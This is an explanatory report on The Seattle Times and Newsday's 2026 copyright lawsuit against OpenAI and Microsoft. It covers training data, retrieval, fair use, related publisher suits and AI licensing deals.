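# The Seattle Times and Newsday copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft

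## The newspapers, the companies and the law in dispute

On 4 September 2026 The Seattle Times Company and Newsday LLC, the publishers of two American regional newspapers, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in the federal district court in Manhattan. They allege that the technology companies copied their journalism without permission, some of it from behind paywalls, and used the copies to train and run the chatbot ChatGPT, Microsoft's assistant Copilot and the AI features of the Bing search engine. The newspapers say these products can repeat or closely paraphrase their articles, giving readers less reason to visit their websites or subscribe, as Jaiswal reported in *Seattle Times, Newsday Sue OpenAI, Microsoft, Alleging Copyright Infringement* (2026). They want damages and the destruction of the datasets and models that contain their work. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company trains its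 models on publicly available data and relies on fair use, the defence in American law that permits some unlicensed copying.

### The two newspapers

The Blethen family has owned The Seattle Times since 1896, according to The Seattle Times and Newsday's *Complaint* (2026). The paper has won 11 Pulitzer Prizes, the leading American awards for journalism, including one in 2020 for its coverage of the Boeing 737 MAX crisis. About 108,000 people subscribe to its digital edition alone, and roughly another 100,000 subscribe to or buy the printed paper. Newsday has covered Long Island and New York City since 1940. It has won 19 Pulitzers, has more than 60,000 digital subscribers, and prints over 65,000 copies a day and 84,000 on Sundays. The plaintiffs describe only the Seattle paper as family-owned. D'Auria (2026), in *Newsday sues OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright infringement*, described both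 companies as privately owned.

Neither newspaper was financially comfortable before chatbots arrived. The Seattle Times newsroom shrank between 2000 and 2010 as classified advertising moved to Craigslist and print advertising fell. Since 2011 the company has sold 7.5 acres of land for $80.9 million and put the money back into the paper. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, its public answer to an earlier, similar case, OpenAI expresses sympathy for the industry's troubles and adds that they predate ChatGPT.

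Both papers now depend heavily on paying readers, and both have gradually restricted free access to their websites. The Seattle Times introduced a metered paywall in spring 2013 that allowed 15 free page views, and it now allows one. Newsday introduced a meter in January 2019 and replaced it in August 2022 with a full paywall, so nonsubscribers can read none of its own editorial text.

These dates bear on the allegation that the companies bypassed the paywalls. A metered paywall lets new visitors in, so an automated program that looks like a new visitor may well receive the article without bypassing anything. A full paywall is harder to get past by accident. The allegation is therefore most plausible for Newsday articles published after August 2022, but much of the training at issue took place earlier. The Seattle Times and Newsday make this allegation "upon information and belief", meaning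 that they believe it but do not know it first-hand. Their terms of service also forbid using articles to train AI, though Newsday's current terms took effect only in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's launch.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company and added a for-profit arm in 2019. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, has run ChatGPT. The plaintiffs allege that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC. They put OpenAI's value at $852 billion and name nine of its corporate entities as defendants.

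Microsoft is the tenth defendant. It first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion, and has committed about $13 billion in all. OpenAI had received at least $11.6 billion of that by the end of September 2025. An agreement announced in October left Microsoft with roughly 27 percent of OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $135 billion. The Seattle Times and Newsday allege that Microsoft also supplied the computing platform on which OpenAI stored and processed the training data, and that it builds the resulting models into Copilot and Bing. These allegations matter because owning shares in a company does not by itself make an investor liable for what the company copies.

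The newspapers also have ties to the companies. Microsoft's philanthropic arm pays for some of The Seattle Times's journalism projects, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. In 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI jointly put $10 million into a fellowship programme on AI in newsrooms, run by the Lenfest Institute, and both newspapers were among its first participants. The Seattle Times says it keeps its editorial independence.

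### How a model uses an article

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), software that produces text by predicting likely next words. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. Training adjusts them. The developer copies a very large body of text into a dataset, and software splits that text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually comes next in the text more likely.

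The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates training with a line from *Pride and Prejudice*. When the training text contains "There are few people in England", one adjustment makes the model slightly more likely to predict "people" after "There are few". After such adjustments across an enormous number of passages, the model can write sentences nobody wrote before, and it may also be able to reproduce some passages from the dataset. Output that repeats a source word for word, or nearly so, is called regurgitation.

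Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) happens after training, when a user asks a question. The U.S. Copyright Office uses the example of asking which show won the Outstanding Drama award at the 2024 Emmys. Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, can turn the question into search queries. The surrounding system sends them to a search engine, retrieves the full text of the top results from CBS, Billboard and other outlets, and adds that text to the user's question. The model then writes its answer from the combined material. Some systems fetch pages live, while others use an index that the developer has copied and stored beforehand.

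The difference matters a lot to newspapers because one article is a tiny part of the text used in training, whereas RAG selects that article because it answers the user's question. RAG can also use a story published the same day the user asks, long after training ended, so a publisher's work could appear in ChatGPT's answers even if it was never in a training dataset.

Copying can occur at three points in all this:

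- **Building the dataset.** Developers download articles, convert them to other formats, filter them and store them, then copy the dataset again onto faster machines for the training itself.
- **Retrieving a page.** Both kinds of RAG make copies, although those from a live search may last only briefly.
- **Producing the answer.** The text on the user's screen may itself reproduce an article.

Anyone with an account can look for copying in the answers, but mostly only the company that built a dataset can see what went into it. This is one reason the newspapers plead so much on information and belief. The law is simpler for the dataset than for the finished model. The U.S. Copyright Office considers that assembling a dataset from copyrighted works clearly involves the owner's right of reproduction, and most of those who sent it comments agreed or did not contest the point. The main dispute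 is over whether the finished model also contains copies. The newspapers argue that a model able to reproduce an article must still contain a copy of it. The Office agrees only in part. It considers that a model's weights can amount to a copy of a work if the model has memorised substantial protected expression from it, but that using the work in training is not enough to establish this.

### What copyright protects in a news story

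To prove infringement, an owner must show a valid copyright and the copying of original elements of the work. The originality requirement matters for newspapers because their most valuable product is often information. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that "no one may copyright facts or ideas", as the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) recounts. Copyright protects an article's expression, meaning its wording and the way its writer selects and arranges the material.

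Newsday's 1974 investigation "The Heroin Trail" traced heroin from Turkish poppy fields to American streets. Copyright protects the reporters' wording but not the route they uncovered, because the route is a fact. Any rival could retell it in its own words the next day without owing Newsday anything under copyright law, however much the reporting had cost.

The law also denies copyright to very short phrases, as the Copyright Office noted in its 2022 study of news publishers, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Study Finds Protections for News Publishers are Adequate* (2022). The Office also cited the merger doctrine, which limits protection where there are only a few ways to say something, as with many headlines. By the Office's reasoning, as described in Copyright Alliance's *Copyright Office Reports Significant Obstacles for Press Publishers*, a service that copies only headlines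 and opening lines is more likely to be taking facts than expression. A paraphrase can still infringe if it keeps an article's structure and much of its phrasing, but not if it only restates the facts.

The three points of copying therefore raise different legal problems. The companies need a defence for a dataset that contains a whole article, because it includes the article's expression, but they may not need one for an answer that gives only the facts in new words.

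The owner of an American work generally cannot sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has acted on an application to register it. An owner who registers late usually also loses the option of statutory damages, which are set within a legal range and can be claimed instead of proving a loss. A daily newspaper publishes so many separate pieces that registering them all on time takes steady administrative work. The Seattle Times and Newsday attach lists of their registered works and allege that OpenAI and Microsoft copied every one.

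The suit also invokes the laws on copyright management information (CMI) and trademark dilution. CMI is the identifying information attached to a work, such as its title, author and copyright notice. Federal law forbids removing it to enable or hide infringement. Trademark dilution is the weakening of a famous name, either by blurring what it identifies or by linking it with poor material.

### Fair use and its four factors

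The companies' main defence to the copyright claims is fair use, which they must prove. Judges decide it case by case, weighing four statutory factors together. OpenAI argues that training and using generative AI is fair use because it is a transformative, "non-expressive" form of analysis that neither substitutes for the original works nor harms their markets. The newspapers answer that the companies copied journalism to compete with it for the same readers and advertisers.

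The statute lists the purpose and character of the use first. Courts ask whether the copying was commercial and whether it was transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose or had a new character. In 1999, the federal appeals court in New York, whose decisions bind the Manhattan judges, considered a business that sold "abstracts" of articles from the Japanese newspaper publisher Nihon Keizai Shimbun. Most of the abstracts were close to direct translations, and the court found them not transformative at all.

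Training a general-purpose model is a much better candidate for fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office, whose views do not bind the courts, thinks such training will often be transformative, since the model can correct grammar or translate an email as well as discuss the news. It is more doubtful that RAG is transformative when it summarises news articles instead of linking to them. The Office also rejects OpenAI's argument that training is "non-expressive", because models absorb how writers choose and order words, which is what expression consists of. It would count the knowing use of illegally accessed works against a developer, though not decisively, so proof that the companies broke through the newspapers' paywalls could weaken their fair use defence.

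Under the second factor, the nature of the work, factual writing receives less protection than fiction, and published writing less than unpublished. Copying a published report of a county budget vote is therefore more likely to be fair use than copying a short story, and a columnist's essay falls between the two. The factor probably helps OpenAI and Microsoft against a newspaper, but it seldom decides a case.

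The third fair use factor is the amount taken. Training generally uses entire articles, which ordinarily counts against the copier, but courts have excused copying whole works when a transformative purpose required it, as when Google scanned millions of books to make them searchable. How much the public can see also matters. A chatbot that prints several paragraphs of a Newsday article is in a weaker position than a search engine that copies the whole article into its index but displays only one line.

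The last factor is the effect on the market for the work. If a reader gets the text of a paywalled Seattle Times investigation from ChatGPT and so never subscribes, the paper has lost a sale of the kind that copyright exists to protect. Lost licence fees can count too. A newer and more contested theory, market dilution, holds that a model can harm a work's market by flooding it with competing text even if no output copies that work. (It has nothing to do with trademark dilution.)

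The rule about facts works against the newspapers here. In the Google Books case of 2015, the New York appeals court reasoned that copyright generally does not recognise the harm when a book loses a sale because a searcher found the fact they wanted in a snippet. OpenAI and Microsoft can make the same argument about a reader who asks a chatbot what happened in Seattle yesterday. The newspapers' best reply is that Google's snippets pointed readers towards books, whereas a chatbot writes a finished answer, and that the companies could offer such answers only after copying whole articles. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers in the older cases against OpenAI were still waiting for a ruling on fair use in early November.

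## 2023 to August 2026: publishers that sued and publishers that signed licences

In July 2023 the Associated Press became the first major news organisation to license its work to OpenAI. Five months later The New York Times sued OpenAI. Other publishers have since chosen to license or sue, and several now do both, licensing articles to one AI company while suing another. Before September 2026 The Seattle Times and Newsday had neither sued OpenAI or Microsoft nor sold them a licence.

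### The newsroom suits

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan on 27 December 2023. According to Bergen (2023), it alleged that they had trained their chatbots on millions of its articles and caused billions of dollars in damages, but it did not demand a specific sum. Most later cases brought by American newsrooms have gone to the same court.

Three digital outlets sued next, on 28 February 2024. The Intercept filed one case, and Raw Story and AlterNet filed another. They sued only over the removal of copyright management information (CMI) from their articles, not for infringement. This legal basis was much narrower than that of the New York Times's case, although *Digital news outlets file lawsuit against OpenAI* (Bauder, 2024) presented the cases as nearly identical. A CMI claim generally does not require copyright registration, which gives small websites a practical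 reason to sue this way. One judge dismissed Raw Story's claims and another let part of The Intercept's continue, according to the case list kept by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright suits.

Regional dailies first sued on 30 April 2024, when eight papers owned by Alden Global Capital, a New York investment fund, filed a joint case. They included the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and The Denver Post, and they hired one of the two law firms already working for The New York Times. The New York Times had negotiated for months before it sued, but the Alden papers did not try to negotiate, according to Axios' *Major U.S. newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for copyright infringement* (2024). The Alden papers demanded unspecified damages, an end to the copying and the destruction of any OpenAI model that incorporates their work, according to Michigan Public's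 *Eight newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for copyright infringement* (2024). The Seattle Times and Newsday now make very similar demands.

The Center for Investigative Reporting, the nonprofit behind Mother Jones and Reveal, sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 June 2024. Unlike The Intercept and Raw Story, it claimed copyright infringement as well as the removal of copyright management information (CMI).

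Newsday first sued over AI in February 2025, when it joined 13 other publishers in a suit against Cohere, a Canadian AI start-up. They alleged that Cohere had used their articles in training and to answer questions about current events. The publishers listed 4,000 articles, according to the trade publication Press Gazette. Newsday had no licence with OpenAI, but at least six of the 14 plaintiffs belonged to groups that had signed one or did so that month, including Condé Nast, The Atlantic and Vox Media.

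Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, PCMag, the games site IGN and Everyday Health, sued OpenAI in federal court in Delaware in April 2025. The case later moved to Manhattan, where it received its New York docket number on 22 May 2025. The Seattle Times and Newsday give that date in their complaint instead of April.

On 26 November 2025, U.S. News & World Report filed a suit alleging that ChatGPT had repeated its material without credit and attributed inaccurate information to it. The same day, nine more Alden papers, including the Boston Herald, the Hartford Courant and The San Diego Union-Tribune, sued OpenAI and Microsoft for more than $10 billion. In March 2026, Encyclopaedia Britannica and its dictionary subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued OpenAI over training, RAG and trademarks. In their trademark claim, they allege that ChatGPT presents invented content as theirs. The Seattle Times and Newsday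 make a similar claim in their complaint.

The largest group of newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 24 June 2026, in *Richner Communications v. Microsoft*, No. 26-cv-5320. Accounts of the group's size vary because some count companies and others count titles. The *Complaint* (Richner Communications and its co-plaintiffs, 2026) lists 35 publishing companies, which together own "nearly 400" local and regional papers. Richner, like Newsday, is based on Long Island. Its co-plaintiffs range from the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette to The New York Amsterdam News, and many are small family businesses. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until 2026, according to Courthouse News' *Newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for mass copyright infringement*. The coalition alleges that OpenAI and Microsoft copied hundreds of thousands of articles. It also argues that its case raises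 little that is new, because similar claims by other publishers have mostly survived motions to dismiss.

Two more publishers sued in August 2026, weeks before The Seattle Times and Newsday did. wikiHow accused OpenAI of copying its instructional articles to produce competing how-to answers. *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Editorial Perfil, an Argentine publisher, sued both OpenAI and Microsoft and believes it is the first Spanish-language publisher to do so. By the end of that month, *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, listed 139 American cases, most of them brought by authors, musicians, video makers and others outside the news business.

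The filing deadline may help explain why so many newspapers sued in 2026. A copyright owner has three years to sue, and the New York federal courts generally count from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it. The New York Times's suit made the allegations widely known in December 2023. A publisher that waited beyond December 2026 would have given OpenAI and Microsoft a better argument that its claims about the early models were too late.

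The Seattle Times and Newsday also argue that the earlier suits put OpenAI and Microsoft on notice from December 2023, so any copying since then was wilful. The suits are evidence that the companies knew publishers objected, but not that the companies believed the objection was right. OpenAI has maintained throughout that its training is fair use.

### One judge for the stage before trial

By early 2025, book authors had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in California and New York, and a YouTube creator had sued in California. In April 2025 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges that can bring similar cases together, sent the California cases to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. They joined the suits by The New York Times, the Daily News, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and Raw Story. The group is called *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright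 Infringement Litigation*, and other cases, such as Ziff Davis's, have since joined it.

The panel can combine cases only for the stage before trial. This mainly avoids repeated work in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence to the other. OpenAI can produce its records on a training dataset once instead of a dozen times, and an engineer can answer questions from all the plaintiffs' lawyers in one session. Plaintiffs can also act together, as when the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked the court in July 2026 to penalise OpenAI for allegedly withholding evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026).

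Before trial, Stein also decides which claims to dismiss, settles disputes over evidence and rules on requests for summary judgment, which is a decision without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. A summary judgment on fair use could end most of a publisher's case before a jury hears it.

Each publisher still has its own lawsuit and must identify its own works, prove that the companies copied them and establish its damages. Evidence that a dataset contained a Times article does not prove that it contained one from Newsday. If a case from another district survives the pretrial stage, it ordinarily goes back there for trial, so Ziff Davis could still face OpenAI in Delaware. The newspapers that sued in Manhattan would go to trial there.

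The Seattle Times could have sued in Washington state, where it and Microsoft have their headquarters, but the panel might then have sent the case to Stein anyway. By filing in Manhattan with Newsday, the paper went directly to a court that was already familiar with the subject and where the companies had not contested jurisdiction in the earlier newspaper cases.

A publisher that sues late can borrow from earlier complaints and benefit from years of argument over evidence that other plaintiffs have already paid for. It may also have to wait for their cases to be decided. When USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, sued OpenAI for $250 million in October 2026, its case joined the consolidated litigation and was paused until the court rules in other cases, according to Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list compiled by a public relations firm.

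A ruling against the Times would not formally bind a publisher that took no part in the case, but Stein would probably apply the same reasoning to that publisher's case unless the facts differed. The most promising difference for a regional newspaper is the effect on its market, where it can offer its own evidence about readers, subscriptions and licences.

### What OpenAI has paid for news

Most of the known licence prices come from press reports collected by Everything-PR, and the companies have confirmed few of them. The main news licences are as follows.

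| Date | Publisher | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Associated Press | None reported; two-year deal |
| December 2023 | Axel Springer (Politico, Business Insider, Bild) | About $13 million a year for three years |
| March 2024 | Le Monde; Prisa Media (El País) | None reported |
| April 2024 | Financial Times | $5 million to $10 million a year |
| May 2024 | News Corp (The Wall Street Journal, The Times of London) | More than $250 million over five years |
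| May 2024 | Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.) | None reported |
| Mid-2024 | The Atlantic; Vox Media; Time | None reported |
| August 2024 | Condé Nast (The New Yorker, Vogue) | None reported |
| October 2024 | Hearst | None reported |
| January to April 2025 | Axios; Schibsted; The Guardian; The Washington Post | None reported |
| May 2026 | Folha de S.Paulo and UOL (Brazil) | None reported |
| September 2026 | Publisher of The Times of India | About $5 million a year |
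| September 2026 | Indian Express Group | About $3 million a year |
| September 2026 | Village Media (Canada) | Funding, software credits and technical help; no sum reported |
| November 2026 | LVMH's media division (Les Echos, Le Parisien); Groupe Figaro | None reported |

The Brazilian newspaper Folha sued OpenAI in São Paulo in August 2025, asking the court to order the destruction of models that used its work. Nine months later, the two signed a commercial agreement that ended the lawsuit. Everything-PR describes this as the first reported case of a publisher's suit against an AI company ending in a licence. It is a useful precedent for The Seattle Times and Newsday, whose suit could also end with a contract and no ruling on fair use.

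The Seattle Times and Newsday allege that OpenAI "has paid more than $300 million" under just three of its news licences. They do not name the three or cite a source for the total. The only footnote in that paragraph of the complaint refers to an article about a deal between The New York Times and Amazon.

The figure can be reconstructed from the reported prices. News Corp's $250 million and Axel Springer's $39 million add up to $289 million, and two or three years of payments to the Financial Times would bring the total above $300 million, although the newspapers may have been counting a different third deal.

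The figure is therefore plausible as the total value of three contracts, but probably too high to be the amount OpenAI had already paid. News Corp's agreement runs until 2029. If OpenAI paid each of the three publishers in equal annual instalments, it would have paid them about $160 million to $175 million in total by the time of the complaint. News Corp has also never confirmed the value of its contract.

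The newspapers also argue that these deals show OpenAI recognises that it needs a licence to use journalism. The deals are better evidence that news has a price than that OpenAI needs a licence. A company may pay to avoid a lawsuit even if it expects to win, or to get something that scraping the web does not provide. Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies* (2024) reports that OpenAI's licences give it direct access to publishers' archives. Several later licences, including those with The Guardian and The Washington Post, cover summaries, extracts or quotations that ChatGPT displays with credit to the publisher. A licence to display current articles doesn't prove that OpenAI needed one to train its models on older articles.

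There is some evidence of a price for training itself. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year to train its models on their work, according to Press Gazette. OpenAI can still answer that a publisher loses no fee if the law lets anyone train without paying, but this assumes that training is fair use, which is the point in dispute. The newspapers' argument also assumes the disputed point, because it treats them as entitled to the fee before a court has decided that they were.

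Licence prices could also limit what the publishers recover. Axios argued in 2024 that The New York Times's claim for billions of dollars was harder to justify when other publishers were accepting millions a year. The nine Alden papers demanded $10 billion in 2025, about 40 times the reported value of News Corp's entire five-year contract. Statutory damages do not depend on market prices in the same way, but a judge or jury may well consider those prices when setting the amount.

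News Corp's contract is a poor guide to what The Seattle Times or Newsday could have earned, because it covers national newspapers in three countries and dozens of regional titles in Australia. Hearst's agreement is a closer comparison, since it includes more than 40 local newspapers, including the Houston Chronicle and the San Francisco Chronicle, but its price is not public. Neither Press Gazette nor Everything-PR lists an OpenAI licence with an independently owned American regional daily. An industry figure interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* said that OpenAI appeared to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. The United States is plainly an exception, though even there OpenAI has mostly chosen national brands and large groups.

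### Amazon, Microsoft and other buyers

In May 2025, while its case against OpenAI continued, The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon, along with material from its cooking site and the sports site The Athletic, for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. Amazon can use the material in its voice assistant Alexa, its shopping assistant Rufus and its foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which it builds other products. The Columbia Journalism Review cites the Times as an example of a publisher that sues one AI company and signs with another.

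This agreement is better evidence of a market for training than most of OpenAI's later licences, because it covers training the models. It also makes it harder to portray the Times as opposed to any use of its journalism by AI companies, since the paper is willing to sell permission and its complaint is that OpenAI and Microsoft never bought it.

Microsoft pays for news too. Press Gazette lists agreements between Microsoft and Axel Springer, the Financial Times, Reuters, Hearst's magazines and the USA Today Network. In late 2025 the magazine publisher People Inc. joined Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, which pays publishers according to how often AI products use their work. In July 2026 the Australian media company Nine signed a separate deal that lets Copilot retrieve Nine's journalism when answering questions and show short extracts with links. Neither deal has a reported price.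 Both mainly concern RAG, so they are stronger evidence that a company can license articles for its answers than that it must license them for training.

Other technology companies also pay publishers. Meta agreed in March 2026 to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for at least three years to use its content in Meta's chatbot and to train Meta's models. By October Google was paying more than 400 publications in a trial of AI features for its news products. Smaller publishers can sell through groups. Since March 2026 the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, has let its members opt in to a scheme run by the AI company Bria, which splits the revenue equally with them.

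The Seattle Times has often turned down similar arrangements. The newspapers say in their complaint that it declined to distribute its articles through Facebook Instant Articles, Apple News+ and Google Showcase, giving up short-term income to protect its relationship with its readers. That history supports its claim that it values control over its work. It may also have left the paper with fewer opportunities when AI licensing began, since Google's first AI deals, in December 2025, mainly built on its existing Showcase partnerships.

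### The newspapers' funding from OpenAI and Microsoft

The Lenfest Institute, a Philadelphia nonprofit that supports local journalism, announced its AI fellowship programme on 22 October 2024. OpenAI and Microsoft promised $10 million in total, with each company giving $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits for the companies' own software and computing services. The first round included The Seattle Times, Newsday, The Philadelphia Inquirer, The Minnesota Star Tribune and Chicago Public Media, with three more newsrooms to follow. If the cash were split equally among all eight, each would receive $625,000.

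Each newsroom received a grant to hire an AI specialist for two years. Newsday planned to build tools to summarise public data for its reporters and readers, and for businesses as a marketing service, according to OpenAI (2024). The Seattle Times planned to use AI in its advertising department to train sales staff and analyse sales. Neither project required the paper to hand over its journalism. Unlike OpenAI's licences, the programme would not give the company direct access to participants' archives, Nieman Lab reported. The grants were not payment for articles, and the announced terms did not give OpenAI or Microsoft permission to train on the articles.

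In May 2021, Microsoft Philanthropies gave The Seattle Times $1 million to create three jobs for three years: a politics reporter, a reporter on the economic recovery after Covid and a graphics reporter. The Seattle Times (2021) promised to label their stories as Microsoft-supported and called the gift its first community investment of $1 million. The gift works out to about $111,000 a year for each job. At that rate, a licence worth $1 million a year, the bottom of the range that OpenAI reportedly offered publishers in 2024, would pay for nine such jobs.

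In May 2026, a few months before the suit, Microsoft pledged $500,000 over two years for reporting jobs in three rural Washington counties where it has data centres. The money went to a statewide fellowship programme, not to The Seattle Times. In *Microsoft backs Washington's expanding news fellowship*, Dudley (2026) welcomed the gift and argued that the creators of local news deserve fair pay. Dudley edits The Seattle Times's Free Press Initiative, which campaigns on the problems facing newspapers. The column also suggested that Microsoft, which had built its success on licensing intellectual property, might persuade universities and nonprofits to stop expecting newspapers to give their work away.

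These ties make the lawsuit awkward for everyone involved but do little to help either side's legal case. The newspapers could accept help with sales software in 2024 and still object to the copying of their articles. Newsday reported that its spokesperson, Tara Rogers, said both papers support responsible AI innovation but must protect their investment in their work. OpenAI and Microsoft can fairly point to the grants as evidence that they want local newspapers to survive. But a grant to a newspaper does not include a licence to its archive, and both companies have signed separate contracts when they wanted a licence.

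### Whether the two sides talked first

The public record contains no account of licensing talks between the newspapers and either company. The Seattle Times and Newsday allege that OpenAI and Microsoft never sought a licence from them, but the newspapers do not say whether they offered one. GeekWire's *Seattle Times sues Microsoft and OpenAI* reported on the day of the suit that it was unclear whether the parties had negotiated.

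Microsoft told GeekWire and Newsday that it was surprised by the suit and was always happy to "sit down and explore solutions". That statement does not rule out earlier talks. Alan Fisco, the chief executive of The Seattle Times, told staff in a memo that suing "was not an easy decision" and that the paper had to defend work that costs it millions of dollars a year.

The Seattle Times and Newsday describe no licensing talks in their complaint, and rely on other publishers' lawsuits to show that OpenAI and Microsoft knew they lacked permission. Publishers that have tried to negotiate often mention it when they sue, because failed talks help to prove that the other side knew this. CNN did so when it sued the AI search company Perplexity in May 2026. The two newspapers therefore probably held no serious negotiations, though they may have had reasons to keep any talks private. A copyright owner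 may sue without first offering to sell a licence, as the Alden papers did in 2024.

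## 4 September 2026: what the complaint says was copied, and how

In their 38-page complaint, The Seattle Times and Newsday allege that their articles were scraped from their websites, put into datasets and used to train models, and that the articles' content reached chatbot answers this way. Newer articles allegedly reach the answers through retrieval. Documents OpenAI has published support the early part of this account, at least for The Seattle Times. The newspapers plead most of the rest "upon information and belief".

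The number of articles is uncertain. GeekWire reported that the suit concerns hundreds of thousands of Seattle Times and Newsday articles, but the sentence containing that figure refers to the articles of "news media publishers, including Plaintiffs", which could mean the whole industry's.

### WebText and WebText2

The best evidence concerns WebText, the dataset OpenAI built for its 2019 model GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they wanted pages people had found worthwhile, because general scrapes of the web contained a lot of unintelligible text. They collected pages linked from Reddit, a discussion site, if the links had earned at least three "karma", a score based on users' votes. This produced 45 million links, none created after December 2017, and slightly more than 8 million documents after the researchers removed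 duplicates and cleaned the text.

OpenAI also published a list of the top 1,000 domains in WebText, and seattletimes.com ranked 221st. OpenAI will therefore find it hard to deny that it copied pages from The Seattle Times's website. But the ranking does not identify the articles or show that the paper owned them. Regional newspapers also publish stories from news agencies, and The Seattle Times's content may belong to "its licensors, and/or its content providers", according to its copyright notice. The newspapers give no ranking for newsday.com.

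OpenAI later expanded the dataset into WebText2 by adding Reddit links from January to October 2018, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Reddit users had therefore posted every link in both datasets before Newsday introduced its metered paywall in January 2019. The Seattle Times already had a metered paywall, but the newspapers do not explain whether a scraper needed to get past it or, if so, how it did.

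### Common Crawl and the Bing index

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that copies large parts of the web into an archive. The newspapers allege only on information and belief that OpenAI trained on it, which is more cautious than they needed to be. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes downloading 41 monthly portions of Common Crawl from 2016 to 2019. OpenAI filtered the text by its similarity to high-quality reference texts, reducing it from 45 terabytes compressed to 570 gigabytes. Newspaper articles probably had a good chance of passing this filter, but the complaint cites no list of the websites that passed.

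The newspapers also allege that Common Crawl saves the full code of each page, including a substantial amount of paywalled material. Some websites send the whole article to every visitor's browser and then cover it with a subscription notice, so a program that saves the code gets the text without breaking in. The newspapers do not say whether their own paywalls worked this way.

The allegations about Microsoft's data have less support. The newspapers believe that Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of the Bing search index and built special crawlers for it. They quote a 2023 interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have the data, we have everything". That remark is too general to establish that the data included newspaper articles, or that Microsoft gave OpenAI the index. The evidence that Microsoft supplied computing power is stronger,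 since OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided, but this does not show that Microsoft chose what to copy.

OpenAI became more secretive after GPT-3. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it declined to describe how it had built the dataset. The newspapers are suing over models from GPT-1 to GPT-5.1 and any successors trained in a similar way, and they list GPT-6 Astra among OpenAI's latest models. For the newer models, they have to infer that OpenAI kept using the older material and collected more. The inference is reasonable because a developer has little reason to discard text it considers good, but confirming it would require OpenAI's internal records.

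### How heavily GPT-3 used WebText2

The newspapers argue that OpenAI valued high-quality sources and deliberately used them more. They rely on the dataset mixture described in the GPT-3 paper. The shares by size below are calculated from the paper's token counts.

| Dataset | Tokens | Share by size | Share of training | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82.2% | 60% | 0.44 |
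| WebText2 | 19 billion | 3.8% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11.0% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

WebText2 held 19 billion of the 499 billion tokens, or 3.8 percent, but supplied 22 percent of the training examples. That is nearly six times its share by size. (The paper's figures do not fit together perfectly. Using WebText2 2.9 times in a run of 300 billion tokens would give it about 18 percent of the training, or nearly five times its share.)

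OpenAI deliberately sampled some datasets more often than others, and its researchers wrote that they favored those they viewed as higher-quality. An article in WebText2 was used in training about three times. An article that appeared only in the Common Crawl portion had less than a 50% chance of being used, although OpenAI would still have copied it into the dataset.

OpenAI weighted WebText2 as a whole, and Reddit users' votes decided what went into it, so the calculation does not show that OpenAI gave newspapers extra weight. A Seattle Times investigation got the same weight as a cooking blog or a software manual with enough karma. The newspapers plead on information and belief that OpenAI favoured "major metropolitan newspapers". To support that claim, they would need to know how many of the 19 billion tokens came from newspapers, which the domain ranking for the original WebText does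 not show.

The newspapers overstate their case when they allege that training continues until a model "can largely reproduce the training text verbatim". Radford and colleagues reported that even their largest GPT-2 model underfit WebText, meaning that it had not learned the text as closely as it could have. GPT-3's training covered less than half of its Common Crawl material. It is much more plausible that models memorise some passages, especially those repeated in training. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, accepts "a small amount of overfitting", or learning particular examples too closely, as a result of repeating the better datasets.

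### Crawlers, robots.txt and terms of service

A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically and copies them. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a small file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, and the file does not physically block anything. The newspapers identify three OpenAI programs:

- GPTBot collects pages that OpenAI may use for training.
- OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search feature.
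- ChatGPT-User opens a page when a user's request calls for it.

OpenAI says publishers can control the first two separately, so a newspaper can refuse training and still appear in ChatGPT's search answers. But it says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person has started the visit.

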